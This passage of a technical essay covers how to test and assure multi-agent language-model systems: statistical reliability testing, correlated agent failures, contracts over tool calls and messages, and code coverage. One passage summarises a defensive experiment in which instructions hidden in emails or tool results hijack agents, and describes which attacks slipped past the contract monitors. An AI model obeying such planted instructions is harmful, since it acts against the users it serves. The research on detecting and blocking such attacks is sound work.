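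Repeated testing can provide useful evidence of reliability. To support the British figure of one failure in 10,000 demands, an operator would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so the full test would cost $150,000 to $450,000. The maker of a safety-critical product could afford that once, but would find it harder to pay for after every change.

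### Testing whether a new version is worse

Engineers running regression tests on ordinary code can treat any new failure as a sign of a fault. But an agent may pass or fail a test by chance, so they have to compare failure rates to decide whether the new version fails more often than the old one.

AgentAssay, an open-source framework for making such comparisons, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to the usual pass and fail. To check an agent against a required pass rate, the software calculates a confidence interval, the range of true pass rates compatible with the results. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent passes 90% of its runs and the requirement is 85%. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 runs and after 100, but a pass after 200.

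When AgentAssay compares two versions, it reports a regression only if the drop in the pass rate is unlikely to be chance and is at least as large as a minimum the team has chosen. It reports a pass only if there were enough runs to make a drop of that size likely to show. By Bhardwaj's formula, a team needs about 215 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a fall from 99% to 98%, which doubles the failure rate, it needs about 2,500 runs of each.

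Sequential testing reduces the average number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. AgentAssay uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Suppose the old version passed 90% of its runs and the team wants to know whether the new one passes only 80%. After each run, the software divides the probability of that outcome at an 80% pass rate by its probability at 90%, and adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. A pass lowers the total by 0.12 and a failure raises it by 0.69, so one failure offsets almost six passes. If the total falls to −2.25, the team accepts the new version, and if it rises to 2.89, the team rejects it. These limits keep the risk of a false alarm at about 5% and the risk of missing the drop at about 10%. The test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a test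 of fixed length. The test treats the old version's rate as known, so the team must already have measured that rate well.

Bhardwaj tried the framework on agents for online shopping, customer support and coding, using five models. The experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227. In the main comparison, the sequential test used 22 runs per check instead of the 100 used by a fixed-length test, reducing the cost by 77.6%.

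That saving applies to an easy case. Every agent passed every run, so the running total always moved in the same direction and the test always stopped at 22 runs. With occasional failures, it would have taken longer. Twenty-two clean runs are also fairly weak evidence, because an agent whose pass rate had dropped to 90% would still produce them about one time in ten. By itself, that result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 13%. Bhardwaj did not deliberately make any version worse, so the experiments do not show how often the method would catch a real regression.

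AgentAssay can also compare how two versions behave. It reduces each run to a list of numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how many steps it took, and tests whether the two versions' lists differ. Bhardwaj reports that this detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates detected none. But without a known change to find, we cannot tell how many of those detections were false alarms, and an agent may change its behaviour without getting worse. The paper's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored runs instead of making new ones. Stored runs are useful for checking whether an agent ever broke a rule, but Bhardwaj acknowledges in a theorem that they cannot in general show whether a new version has regressed, because someone has to run the new version first.

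Teams often watch a live success rate and release the agent when the rate looks high enough, which undermines any test that assumes a fixed number of runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a method that allows for this. The software starts with some imaginary money and bets part of it on the success of each run, at odds that would be fair if the agent exactly met the required rate. The team accepts the agent once the money has grown twentyfold. If the agent does not exceed the required rate, the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching twentyfold is at most 5%, however often the team looks. In 8,000 simulated sequences of runs by an agent exactly at the required rate, the method wrongly accepted the agent at most 4.7% of the time with each of six bet sizes.

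### From reliable agents to a reliable system

Teams may know how reliable each agent is before they have tested the whole system. Suppose ten agents work in series, so that all of them must succeed, and each succeeds on 99% of tasks. If their failures are independent, the system succeeds on 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of tasks. If the team doesn't know how the failures are related, it can only conclude that the system's success rate is between 90% and 99%. The rate is 99% if all ten agents fail on the same 1% of tasks, and 90% if no two ever fail on the same task.

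These limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For m agents in series, the upper bound is the lowest individual success rate, and the lower bound is the sum of the success rates minus (m − 1), or zero if that is negative. The range in the example is narrow only because the agents are so reliable. For four agents that each succeed on 75% of tasks, it runs from 0% to 75%.

Whether it is safe to assume that agents fail independently depends on how they are arranged. For two agents, the probability that both succeed is the product of their success rates plus the covariance of their outcomes. The probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the same covariance. If the agents tend to fail on the same tasks, the covariance is positive, and multiplying the rates underestimates both probabilities. This is safe for agents in series, because they are more reliable than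 estimated, but dangerous if the second agent is a backup or a check on the first, because both fail more often than estimated.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the dependence directly by giving pairs of agents shopping and finance tasks, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and scoring the results with ordinary code. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another, and each of three pairings received 6,000 tasks. When both agents ran the same small model, Mistral Small 24B, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%.

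| Outcome for two agents with the same model | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Both fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

Both agents failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. The paper advises against multiplying reliabilities whenever agents share a model. That is sound advice for backups and reviewers, but the paper's own proof shows that for agents in series, the product underestimates the system's reliability.

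In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can cause the second agent's failure. This may explain part of the overlap but cannot explain all of it, because agents that never saw each other's output also tended to fail together. Replacing one agent's model with a different one weakened the association in every arrangement, though it remained strong. Choosing the replacement from a different company made no consistent further difference. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better or worse one. The experiment used only six task generators, so some of the overlap may reflect kinds of task that were too hard for both agents.

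Engineers found correlated failures in conventional software long before language models. A common idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that applies equally well to agents. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

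Testing can reveal strong dependence between versions, but cannot rule out the weak dependence that matters at very low failure rates. In Butler and Finelli's example, each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

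Bhardwaj and colleagues also developed a way to bound the reliability of a whole system from measurements of its parts, without assuming independence. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 different patterns. The probability of each pattern is unknown, but the probabilities must match the measurements, within statistical error. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the lowest probability of complete success that fits those measurements. The researchers applied the method to four agents with the same model on 717 tasks. Using the success rates of single agents and pairs, they calculated that all four would succeed on at least 24.6% of tasks. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3%.

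In this case the team had run all four agents on the same tasks, so it could simply have counted the complete successes, which gives a lower bound of about 50%. Measuring every group of three takes nearly as much work as running the whole system, so the method is most useful when a full run is impossible or very expensive. Otherwise, testing the assembled system is better.

A team might prefer to fit a standard statistical model of dependence, which usually gives a higher figure. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case in which such a model matched every single and pairwise success rate for three agents but estimated the probability of complete success at 39%, when the true value was 33%. With 250 tasks, the model's 95% lower bound was correct in only 36% of simulations. With 2,000 tasks, it was correct in only 1%, because the extra data made the estimate more precise but left it too high.

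Agents in series are also harder to test because each agent's reliability depends on what it receives from the one before. In the experiments, the second agent, a copy of Mistral Small, failed on 37.2% of tasks when another copy did the first step, but on only 5.9% when a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, did it. A team therefore cannot assume that an agent's success rate with one partner will be the same with another. Multiplying the agents' success rates does give the exact rate for the whole series if the team measures each agent only on tasks that all the earlier agents handled correctly, but that again requires running the agents together.

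### Independent runs and realistic requests

The rule of three, the regression tests and the bounds on whole systems all rely on runs being independent, or nearly so. Bhardwaj lists several reasons they may not be: the provider may return a stored reply when a request is repeated, rate limits may affect some runs and not others, and the provider may update the model during the test. At the extreme, if the service is fully deterministic, 300 repeats of one request count as a single observation.

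Partial dependence between runs also weakens the evidence. Suppose a tester sends ten different requests 30 times each, and the correlation between repeats of the same request is 0.5. A standard formula divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 15.5, so the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones. If all 300 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 15%, compared with 1% if the runs were independent. Testers can avoid most of this loss by using 300 different requests.

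Bhardwaj and colleagues checked whether failures in their experiments clustered over time. They found very little clustering, and at worst it made their confidence intervals about 7% too narrow. But they ran all the experiments in about four hours on one day, so the check can't show how results change from week to week.

Even independent runs measure a failure rate only for the mix of requests that the tester used. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a program's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

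A small difference between the mix of requests in testing and in service could greatly change the airline workflow's failure rate. Suppose the workflow mishandles half of all seat changes that customers phrase as a question, such as "Is 14C free?", and handles everything else correctly. If these questions make up 1% of test requests, the workflow fails on 0.5% of all test requests and has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If they make up 10% of real customers' requests, it fails on 5% of all requests in service.

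Testers can guard against a change in the mix of requests by testing each kind separately. If they show that the failure rate is below 1% for every kind, it is below 1% for any mixture of them. This takes at least 300 runs without a failure for each kind, and it works only if the list of kinds is complete, which is hard to ensure when customers can write whatever they like. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against someone looking for a failure. If one request in 10,000 makes an agent do something dangerous, an attacker who finds that request can send it as often as they want.

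## Interfaces written in natural language

A failure rate shows how often a system fails, but not which component is at fault. In conventional integration testing, engineers can identify the faulty component by checking each one against the terms of its interface. If a sensor sends airspeed in knots and the interface control document requires metres per second, the sensor is at fault and its makers have to fix it. The second premise behind a passed test is that engineers can detect such violations. In an agent system, many of the interface terms are written in English, and some depend entirely on how the receiving agent interprets a message.

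### Format, values, behaviour and meaning

An interface can specify the format, permitted values, required behaviour and meaning of an exchange. For the airspeed sensor, the format might be a 16-bit number at a set position in each message, with permitted values from 0 to 400. The required behaviour might be that the sensor sends a new value every 20 milliseconds and the receiver ignores all values until the sensor reports that it has started up. The meaning of the number is the aircraft's speed relative to the surrounding air, in metres per second. Confusing knots with metres per second is an error of meaning that a range check would miss, because 150 is a plausible airspeed in either unit.

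Conventional interface documents cover all four. NASA's *Interface Design Description* recommends specifying the format and content of each data element down to the bit. A NASA outline for interface requirements adds message timing, error detection and initialisation. The European space standard *Interface Control Document (ICD)* (ECSS, 2015) includes units, tolerances, limits on use, and behaviour in normal and abnormal conditions. An interface control document need not describe everything a component does. BSI's *space systems subsystems or units to spacecraft interface control document*, a standard for spacecraft suppliers, leaves functions and performance to other documents, such as technical specifications.

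A written definition is usually enough to fix the meaning of a number because people decide how to interpret it before the system runs. A programmer decides what the receiving code does with the airspeed, and the code then treats every value the same way. A single test at a known speed would expose a wrong unit, and once fixed, the error would not return unless someone changed the code.

A tool schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments that a tool accepts, and it usually specifies less. In the code that AgentOps reproduces, `update_seat` accepts two strings, a confirmation number and a new seat. A call without a seat is invalid, but "14C", "99Z" and "somewhere quiet" are valid strings. A developer could require one or two digits followed by a letter, which would exclude "somewhere quiet" but not "99Z". The developer explains what each argument means to the model in a line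 of English.

The handoff to the seat-booking agent has no arguments, so the model only chooses which transfer to make. According to OpenAI, a developer can add arguments such as a reason for the transfer, but a reason is a string, so any sentence is valid. In the JavaScript version of the software, one kind of schema makes the program validate the arguments before the developer's code receives them, while another only describes them to the model. OpenAI says these arguments do not replace the next agent's main input, which is the conversation. The schema therefore does not cover the text that most affects what the next agent does.

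| What an interface can fix | Interface control document | `update_seat` | Handoff in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Down to the bit | Named arguments | Only the call that makes the transfer |
| Types and ranges | Both | Two strings, no ranges | Any text is valid |
| Behaviour before and after | Timing, start-up, errors | A flight number must be present | Open, apart from the flight number that code fills in |
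| Meaning | Units and definitions | A line of English per argument | Open |

### "She is fine with moving"

Suppose the airline's developers add a summary to the seat-booking handoff and filter out the earlier conversation to keep the agent's input short. They also give the seat-booking agent access to a seat map. A customer in 12C, an aisle seat, writes, "I'm fine with moving if I can sit next to my son in 14B." The triage agent correctly hands her over to the seat-booking agent, with the summary "Her son is in 14B. She is fine with moving."

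Other passengers have both seats beside 14B. The seat-booking agent reads the summary as consent to any seat and calls `update_seat` with 17E, the nearest free one. The customer has lost her aisle seat and is still three rows from her son.

Conventional checks would probably not have caught this error. The handoff has the right format, and its summary is text, as the schema requires. `update_seat` receives two strings and finds a flight number in the shared record. If the tool also checked that 17E exists and is free, that check would pass too. The updated record contains the seat that the agent requested. All of these results would be the same if the customer had agreed to 17E, so even together they can't show whether she did. The seat-booking agent never received the second half of her sentence, which contained the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

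It is also unclear which agent is at fault. The triage agent left out a condition, but summaries should be short, and this one is mostly accurate. The seat-booking agent read the sentence as many people would. Engineers who disagreed about the airspeed could look up the required unit, but there is no written requirement for how to word or interpret the summary.

Under the default setting, the seat-booking agent would have seen the customer's own words and might well have asked her before moving her. That makes this mistake less likely but no easier to detect. The agent would still have to decide whether a seat across the aisle counts as "next to", and no check would fail if it decided wrongly.

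Adding a true-or-false argument called `consents_to_move` would not prevent the misreading, because the triage agent would probably set it to true, which is a valid value. A list of acceptable seats would work better. If the triage agent listed 14A and 14C, ordinary code could reject 17E. This check would catch any disagreement between the two agents, but not a mistake in the list itself. If the passenger confirmed the exact seat with a button, neither agent would have to interpret her consent.

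### Preconditions, assumptions and guarantees

Design by contract is a software engineering method for dividing responsibility at an interface. Each component has preconditions, which must be true before it runs, and postconditions, which must be true afterwards. The caller is responsible for the preconditions and, if they hold, the called component is responsible for the postconditions. When something goes wrong, engineers can identify the component at fault by finding the first condition that failed.

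The airline workflow already has one precondition, that `update_seat` stops with an error if the record has no flight number. But the code stores the new seat before checking for the flight number, so a failed call can still change the record. A tester would find this by calling the tool on a record without one and then inspecting the record.

Assume-guarantee reasoning applies the same idea to chains of components. Each component's contract consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour that applies only while the assumption holds. If each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption, engineers can reason about the whole chain without examining the inside of each component. In the airline workflow, the function that runs during the seat-booking handoff guarantees that the record contains a flight number, which satisfies the assumption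 of `update_seat`. If a programmer later let the question-answering agent hand customers straight to the seat-booking agent without running that function, nothing would satisfy the assumption, and the check would fail for any customer who had not already taken the normal route.

This small chain also shows that a contract protects only what its conditions state. The demonstration uses a random flight number, which passes the check even though it is unrelated to the customer's booking. An airline could fix that by making the tool look up the booking, because bookings are structured data. For the handoff in English, the triage agent would have to guarantee something like "the summary includes every condition that the customer attached to her request". Engineers can write that guarantee down, and the seat-booking agent can assume it, but ordinary code cannot check whether it holds.

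*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) applies design by contract to teams of agents that write software. The preconditions and postconditions are lists of documents. For example, a reviewing agent must receive certain inputs and produce a review log. Agents exchange messages with typed contents, and a task moves to its next stage only after a verification step.

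On a set of short programming problems, the number of failures fell from 256 to 92 with one model and from 112 to 34 with another. On larger programs, it fell from 67 to 29 with the second model but only from 103 to 90 with the first, and the first model's count of misunderstandings between agents stayed at nine. A language model produced these counts. Mao and colleagues did not test the contracts separately from the typed messages and the staged process, so we cannot tell how much the contracts contributed. Also, a rule that a review log must exist does not ensure that the review was any good.

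### Contracts over a sequence of tool calls

An agent can affect a booking only through a tool call, and tool calls have a fixed structure. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines contracts over an agent's trace, the sequence of its actions. Two of its three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software the paper's system builds on.

Each contract consists of a set of predicates V, an assumption A and a guarantee G. A predicate is a test that ordinary code can evaluate at each step, such as whether the agent is calling a certain tool, whether an amount is below a limit or whether an argument equals a stored value. Some predicates describe the agent's actions and others describe its environment, which includes tool results, permissions and other agents. The assumption uses only predicates about the environment. A session satisfies the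 contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails.

Both A and G are formulas in a temporal logic for finite sequences, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. In this notation, a rule for the airline could be

G(Call(`update_seat`) → Match(`new_seat`, `confirmed_seat`)),

where the G at the front means "always". Whenever the agent calls `update_seat`, the new seat must equal the seat stored when the customer pressed the confirmation button. Temporal operators also allow rules about order, such as no refund before an approval. A check that looks at one call at a time would miss a violation of such a rule, because the refund may be a perfectly valid call.

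While the session is running, the software gives each contract one of three verdicts:

- IDLE means that the environment has broken the assumption and nothing that happens later can repair it, so the agent no longer owes the guarantee.
- FAIL means that the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair, and the assumption has not permanently failed.
- ACTIVE covers everything else, including obligations that the agent has yet to meet.

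Suppose a contract assumes that the seat map never returns an error and guarantees a confirmation email after every seat change. After a change, the contract stays ACTIVE while the email is outstanding. If the session ends before the email is sent, the verdict becomes FAIL. If the seat map returns an error, the verdict is IDLE, and engineers know to look at the seat map instead of the agent. The software can block a call before the tool runs or apply the same contracts to a recorded session, and it always gives the same trace the same verdict.

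Xiao and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare, with 40 tasks in each. Written procedures permitted some of the tasks and forbade others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
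| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

The contracts blocked as many forbidden tasks as the second language model did, without stopping most of the permitted ones. When the agent ran on a weaker model, the contracts still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the share blocked fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was only in the instructions. A newer second model would probably do better, but it would still add a model call to every action.

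These procedures suit the method because most of their rules concern whether a certain tool ran or returned success. Even so, the contracts omitted some rules, which can happen even when each contract checks its own rule correctly. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe sessions from many models, the contracts detected about 75% of them. Giving the software perfect information about the most influential event raised this only to 75.4%, so the remaining failures came from gaps in the rules rather than misread events. For sessions by Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, the contracts detected only 55%.

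A second experiment used recorded attacks with instructions hidden in emails or other tool results. The contracts blocked a consequential call if its target came from a tool result and was not one the task required. Across 22 models, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call, and some of these worked entirely through its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values, just as 17E is a real, free seat but the wrong one for this customer.

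In a third test, on 571 records of agent behaviour, the contracts caught 87% of the unsafe cases, and 97% of their alarms were correct. Xiao and colleagues describe the cases the contracts missed as "semantic rather than procedural".

The fourth result comes from another customer-service benchmark, where Claude 3.7, an older model, reached the right final state in all four attempts on between 25% and 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When the agent also had to obey every procedural rule in all four attempts, the figure was zero in all three domains. This drop is less dramatic than it looks, because almost all of it came from a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without this rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. Contracts make such violations easy to count, but someone still has to decide which ones affect safety.

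This method does use English when someone writes the contracts. A language model translates written policies into formulas, software translates the formulas back into English, and people review them. People therefore settle how to interpret the rules in a document before the system runs, as aviation engineers do with the definition of airspeed.

### Contracts over messages

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) covers the messages between agents as well as their tool calls. Its message-action trace has a record for every step, containing the agent and its role, what the agent did, what came back, the evidence it relied on and the result of each contract check. A step contract is a yes-or-no test of one record, and a trace contract is a yes-or-no test of the whole run or the run so far.

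With these records, software can find the first step that violated a contract, and engineers can replay the run. While the system is running, a separate component can allow, block or rewrite an action, for example by turning a payment into a request for approval.

Software can check many useful contracts of this kind without interpreting the messages. One template requires a verification step shortly before any action with outside effects. Another, the progress contract, requires the total number of unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries to fall at least once in any window of a chosen length unless the run ends. In the airline workflow, the triage agent and a specialist could pass a customer back and forth indefinitely, and the progress contract would catch this even though every handoff is valid.

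*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a real case in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan's contracts set budgets for tokens, tool calls and time, and end the task when it exceeds any of them. These limits can stop such a loop without any information about what the agents are discussing.

Checking what a message claims is harder. Paduraru and colleagues propose splitting the final answer into separate claims, linking each to evidence in the trace, and using a verifier to check whether the evidence supports the claim. The verifier may be an exact-match check, a model that tests whether one text follows from another, or a language model.

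A developer could apply the same procedure to handoff summaries. For "She is fine with moving", the evidence is the customer's message. A search for matching words would find "fine with moving" and accept the claim. A good language model would probably detect the condition missing from the summary, but not every time. The contract still gives a yes-or-no verdict, which is only as reliable as the model's reading of the message. Paduraru and colleagues present definitions and measures without an experiment, so their paper does not show how often such a verifier is wrong.

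### The case for probabilistic contracts

If a verifier is sometimes wrong, a contract that depends on it cannot be guaranteed to hold in every case. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that contracts for agents should instead hold with a stated probability. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit three rooms, bring water if a resident needs it and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

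Their argument starts from the premise that safe operation has three parts. The plan must match what the caregiver wants and is allowed to request. The robot must be in surroundings where it is certified to work. It must also move without colliding with anyone or pressing too hard.

The next premise is that the information needed to judge each part becomes available at a different time. Software can compare the plan with the caregiver's request before the robot acts. It needs current sensor data to learn that one of the rooms is closed for a clinical procedure, and it can judge a movement only while the robot is moving.

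Bensalem and colleagues add that each judgement has to come at the right time. Permission must come before action because physical actions are often irreversible. Making the other two judgements early would require guessing about the world or restricting the robot so tightly that it could hardly work. They conclude that a safe system needs at least three stages of checking, where each stage guarantees what the next one assumes.

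The last premise is that language models are nondeterministic and that sensors and surroundings are uncertain, so each guarantee can hold only with some probability. These probabilities combine like the success rates of agents in series.

The premises about timing are convincing, and they apply to simpler systems too. For example, an airline cannot know that a seat is free until it checks. But the premises support a conclusion about when to check more than one about how many components should do the checking. Bensalem and colleagues accept that a single component could contain all three stages, so their claim that the architecture is "structurally required" is weaker than it sounds.

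The paper's appendix gives a better reason for using probabilities than nondeterminism, much of which engineers can remove. A checker may give the same verdict on the same plan every time and still approve some plans that it should reject. The probability then describes the share of requests that it judges correctly. On this reading, a contract needs a probability wherever a component has to interpret language or sensor data. The rule that the new seat must match the confirmed one does not need a probability, although the code that enforces it could contain a bug.

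Measuring these probabilities raises the same problems of dependence as measuring an agent system's failure rate, and the operator has to repeat the measurements after replacing the model. Bensalem and colleagues also want contracts that degrade gradually, so that a small departure from an assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. Engineers can measure how far a speed departs from a limit, but they again lack a suitable measure of distance for language, as Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge. "She is fine with moving" is very close in wording to what the customer wrote, but it omits the condition and so changes which seats she has accepted.

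Their framework also covers only one agent. Its first stage checks a plan against a person's request and guarantees nothing about messages between agents. Bensalem and colleagues call this the most important extension still to be made, and suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a verified human. Such a layer could establish that the seat request came from the customer, but not necessarily that the triage agent had summarised it correctly.

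### Can a contract on natural language be enforced?

An agent system can have enforceable contracts even when its interfaces are written in natural language. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, agents received requests and reasoned in English, but ordinary code still reliably blocked forbidden actions because the contracts applied to the tool calls that followed. The second premise therefore does not fail completely for agent systems, and a passed integration test can provide some evidence that the agents kept to their interfaces.

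Developers can therefore enforce more by attaching obligations to actions instead of messages. For example, the vague obligation to respect the customer's wishes becomes a rule that the seat in the call must match the seat she confirmed. If the seat-booking agent tries to book 17E without confirmation, a test of the workflow records a violation even if the customer would have been happy with the seat.

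This requires the customer to press a button, and a workflow that asked for confirmation of everything would lose much of the benefit of using agents. Developers therefore have to choose which obligations justify this extra step. In the hospital version of the workflow, a prescription change clearly would.

The approach does not help when an agent's reply is itself what causes harm. The lookup tool gives a baggage limit of 50 pounds. If the question-answering agent tells a customer that the limit is 60, there is no later tool call where code could intervene. Comparing the numbers in the reply with those in the tool's result would catch this error, but not a reply that gives the right number for the wrong kind of bag. Similarly, if an agent wrongly told a nurse that a patient had no allergies, the patient could be harmed without any further action by the software.

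The only general check on such messages is another reader, either a person or a model. That reader is useful if engineers know how often it misses a bad message and how often it rejects a good one. In the customer-service experiment, the second language model blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted ones. Because agents tend to fail on the same tasks, a model's miss rate on ordinary messages may understate its miss rate on messages that the agent has misread. A pass from such a reader is evidence about what a message means, but it is weaker evidence than a pass from a range check, and engineers have to measure how strong it is.

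### Organisations that already run on language

Hospitals, airlines and control towers depend on people talking to each other, and no software checks what they mean. If that is acceptable, objecting to language-model agents that communicate the same way may seem unreasonable.

Organisations where misunderstandings can kill people have considerably restricted their language. Pilots read a clearance back to the controller, who listens for mistakes. In 1977, a crew at Tenerife radioed that they were "now at takeoff". The controller thought the aircraft was waiting in position, but it was already accelerating towards another aircraft on the runway, and 583 people died in the collision. Aviation authorities later reserved the word "takeoff" for giving, cancelling or acknowledging the clearance. The crew's phrase was ambiguous in the same way as "fine with moving", and the remedy was a narrower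 vocabulary and a confirmation step.

Agent systems can use the same remedy. Code could require the seat-booking agent to read back the exact seat, and wait for the customer's answer before allowing the change. To that extent the objection is right, because an interface in ordinary language can be safe enough if the dangerous parts of the exchange have a fixed form.

Organisations also rely on incentives that agents lack. Economists call most human agreements incomplete contracts because they cannot cover every situation in advance. People fill the gaps partly because they will deal with each other again and could lose a job, a licence or a lawsuit. Ye and Tan point out that an agent usually exists for a single task, so penalties against it have no effect, and they rely on limits built into the software instead. Penalties against the company that operates the agent can still give it a reason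 to test carefully, but they do not help its engineers detect a misread message.

Airlines and hospitals also require more than a few successful conversations before they trust their staff to understand each other. Controllers and doctors qualify through long supervised practice, and their employers change procedures after studying incidents and near misses. The safety record of these organisations is evidence for that whole arrangement. To rely on that record for an agent system, an operator would need comparable experience of how the agents misunderstand each other, and would have to rebuild at least some of that experience after changing the model.

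## What structural coverage measures, and why it says little about a neural network

An agent system can meet every contract during testing because no test reached the faulty part. The third premise behind a passed test is that engineers can tell how much of the implementation the tests exercised. For ordinary code, they measure this with structural coverage. With a neural network, a single input may be enough to cover 100% of the code, but the tester learns almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

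### Statements, decisions and independent effects

Suppose the airline adds a rule that `update_seat` may change a seat only if the customer has confirmed the new one (A) and either has a ticket that includes free seat choice (B) or has paid a fee (C). In the code, this becomes "if A and (B or C), change the seat". Testers call A, B and C conditions, because each is true or false and contains no further logic. They call the whole expression a decision.

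Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests have executed. One test with a confirmed seat and a suitable ticket executes both the check and the seat change, so it covers every statement in the rule. Decision coverage also requires each decision to have come out both true and false. A second test, in which the same customer has not confirmed the seat, makes the decision false. But the customer pays no fee in either test, so both tests would still pass if the programmer had left fees out of the rule.

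MC/DC closes this gap, because each condition needs a pair of tests that, in the basic form of the measure, differ in that condition alone and have different outcomes. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for this decision:

| Test | Confirmed (A) | Free choice (B) | Fee paid (C) | Seat changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
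| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the customer has confirmed the seat, so they show the effect of A. Tests 1 and 3 show the effect of B, and tests 3 and 4 show the effect of C. The tester has little choice of tests. The ticket type matters only when the customer has confirmed the seat and has not paid, so tests 1 and 3 are required, and test 4 is required for a similar reason.

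A decision with n separate conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ for every combination. NASA recommends MC/DC where testing every combination is impractical. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports that, of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne units from Level A systems, four-fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while the MC/DC minimum of 37 tests would take less than half a second. DO-178C requires only decision coverage at Level B and only statement coverage at Level C.

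Even full MC/DC can miss a simple mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". The tool will now move any customer who has paid the fee, confirmed or not. All four tests still give the expected results and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The tester could have caught the mistake by showing the effect of A with a customer who had paid, but MC/DC does not require that choice.

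Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, estimates how often such mistakes escape by counting every wrong true-or-false function as a possible error. Three conditions allow 256 functions, and four different tests rule out 240 of the 255 wrong ones, while two tests rule out only 192. Chilenski concludes that MC/DC has a high chance of detecting logic errors relative to the number of tests it needs, but does not guarantee that it will detect them.

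Coverage also depends on how the programmer wrote the code. "(A and B) or (A and C)" means the same as "A and (B or C)", but A appears twice in the first expression. DO-178B, the previous edition of the guidance, counts each appearance as a separate condition, even though a tester cannot change one A without changing the other. Chilenski therefore recommends a looser form of MC/DC, in which other conditions may change as long as they cannot affect the outcome.

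### What engineers learn from an uncovered line

Hayhurst and colleagues stress that coverage is a measure, not a kind of test. Engineers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and only then check which code did not run. Suppose a programmer has added a branch to `update_seat` that lets airline staff skip the confirmation, and no requirement mentions staff. Tests based on the requirements won't use a staff account, so they all pass. The coverage tool reports that the branch never ran, and the engineers have to find out why.

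If the airline wants this behaviour but nobody wrote it down, they add the missing requirement and a test for it. If nobody wants it, the branch is an unintended function and they remove it. If the branch did have a requirement, the fault would lie in the tests. Chilenski writes that the problem he noticed most often was undocumented design or coding decisions.

The engineers could raise the coverage figure by reading the branch and writing a test to match, but they would naturally take whatever the code does as the expected result, so the test would not check whether the code is correct. Such tests also cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, because there is no code for it. The official guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote asks for additional tests to be based on requirements too.

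Chilenski regards coverage mainly as a check on the development process, and only secondarily as a way to find errors. He argues that every decision in a program reflects a situation the developers thought needed special handling, so an uncovered branch points to a situation the testers overlooked. If all the requirements-based tests pass and together cover all the code, engineers can be more confident that the program does nothing beyond its requirements.

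This reasoning relies on two features of ordinary programs. Different behaviours usually involve different code, as with the branch for staff, and a person can trace each piece of code to the reason for it.

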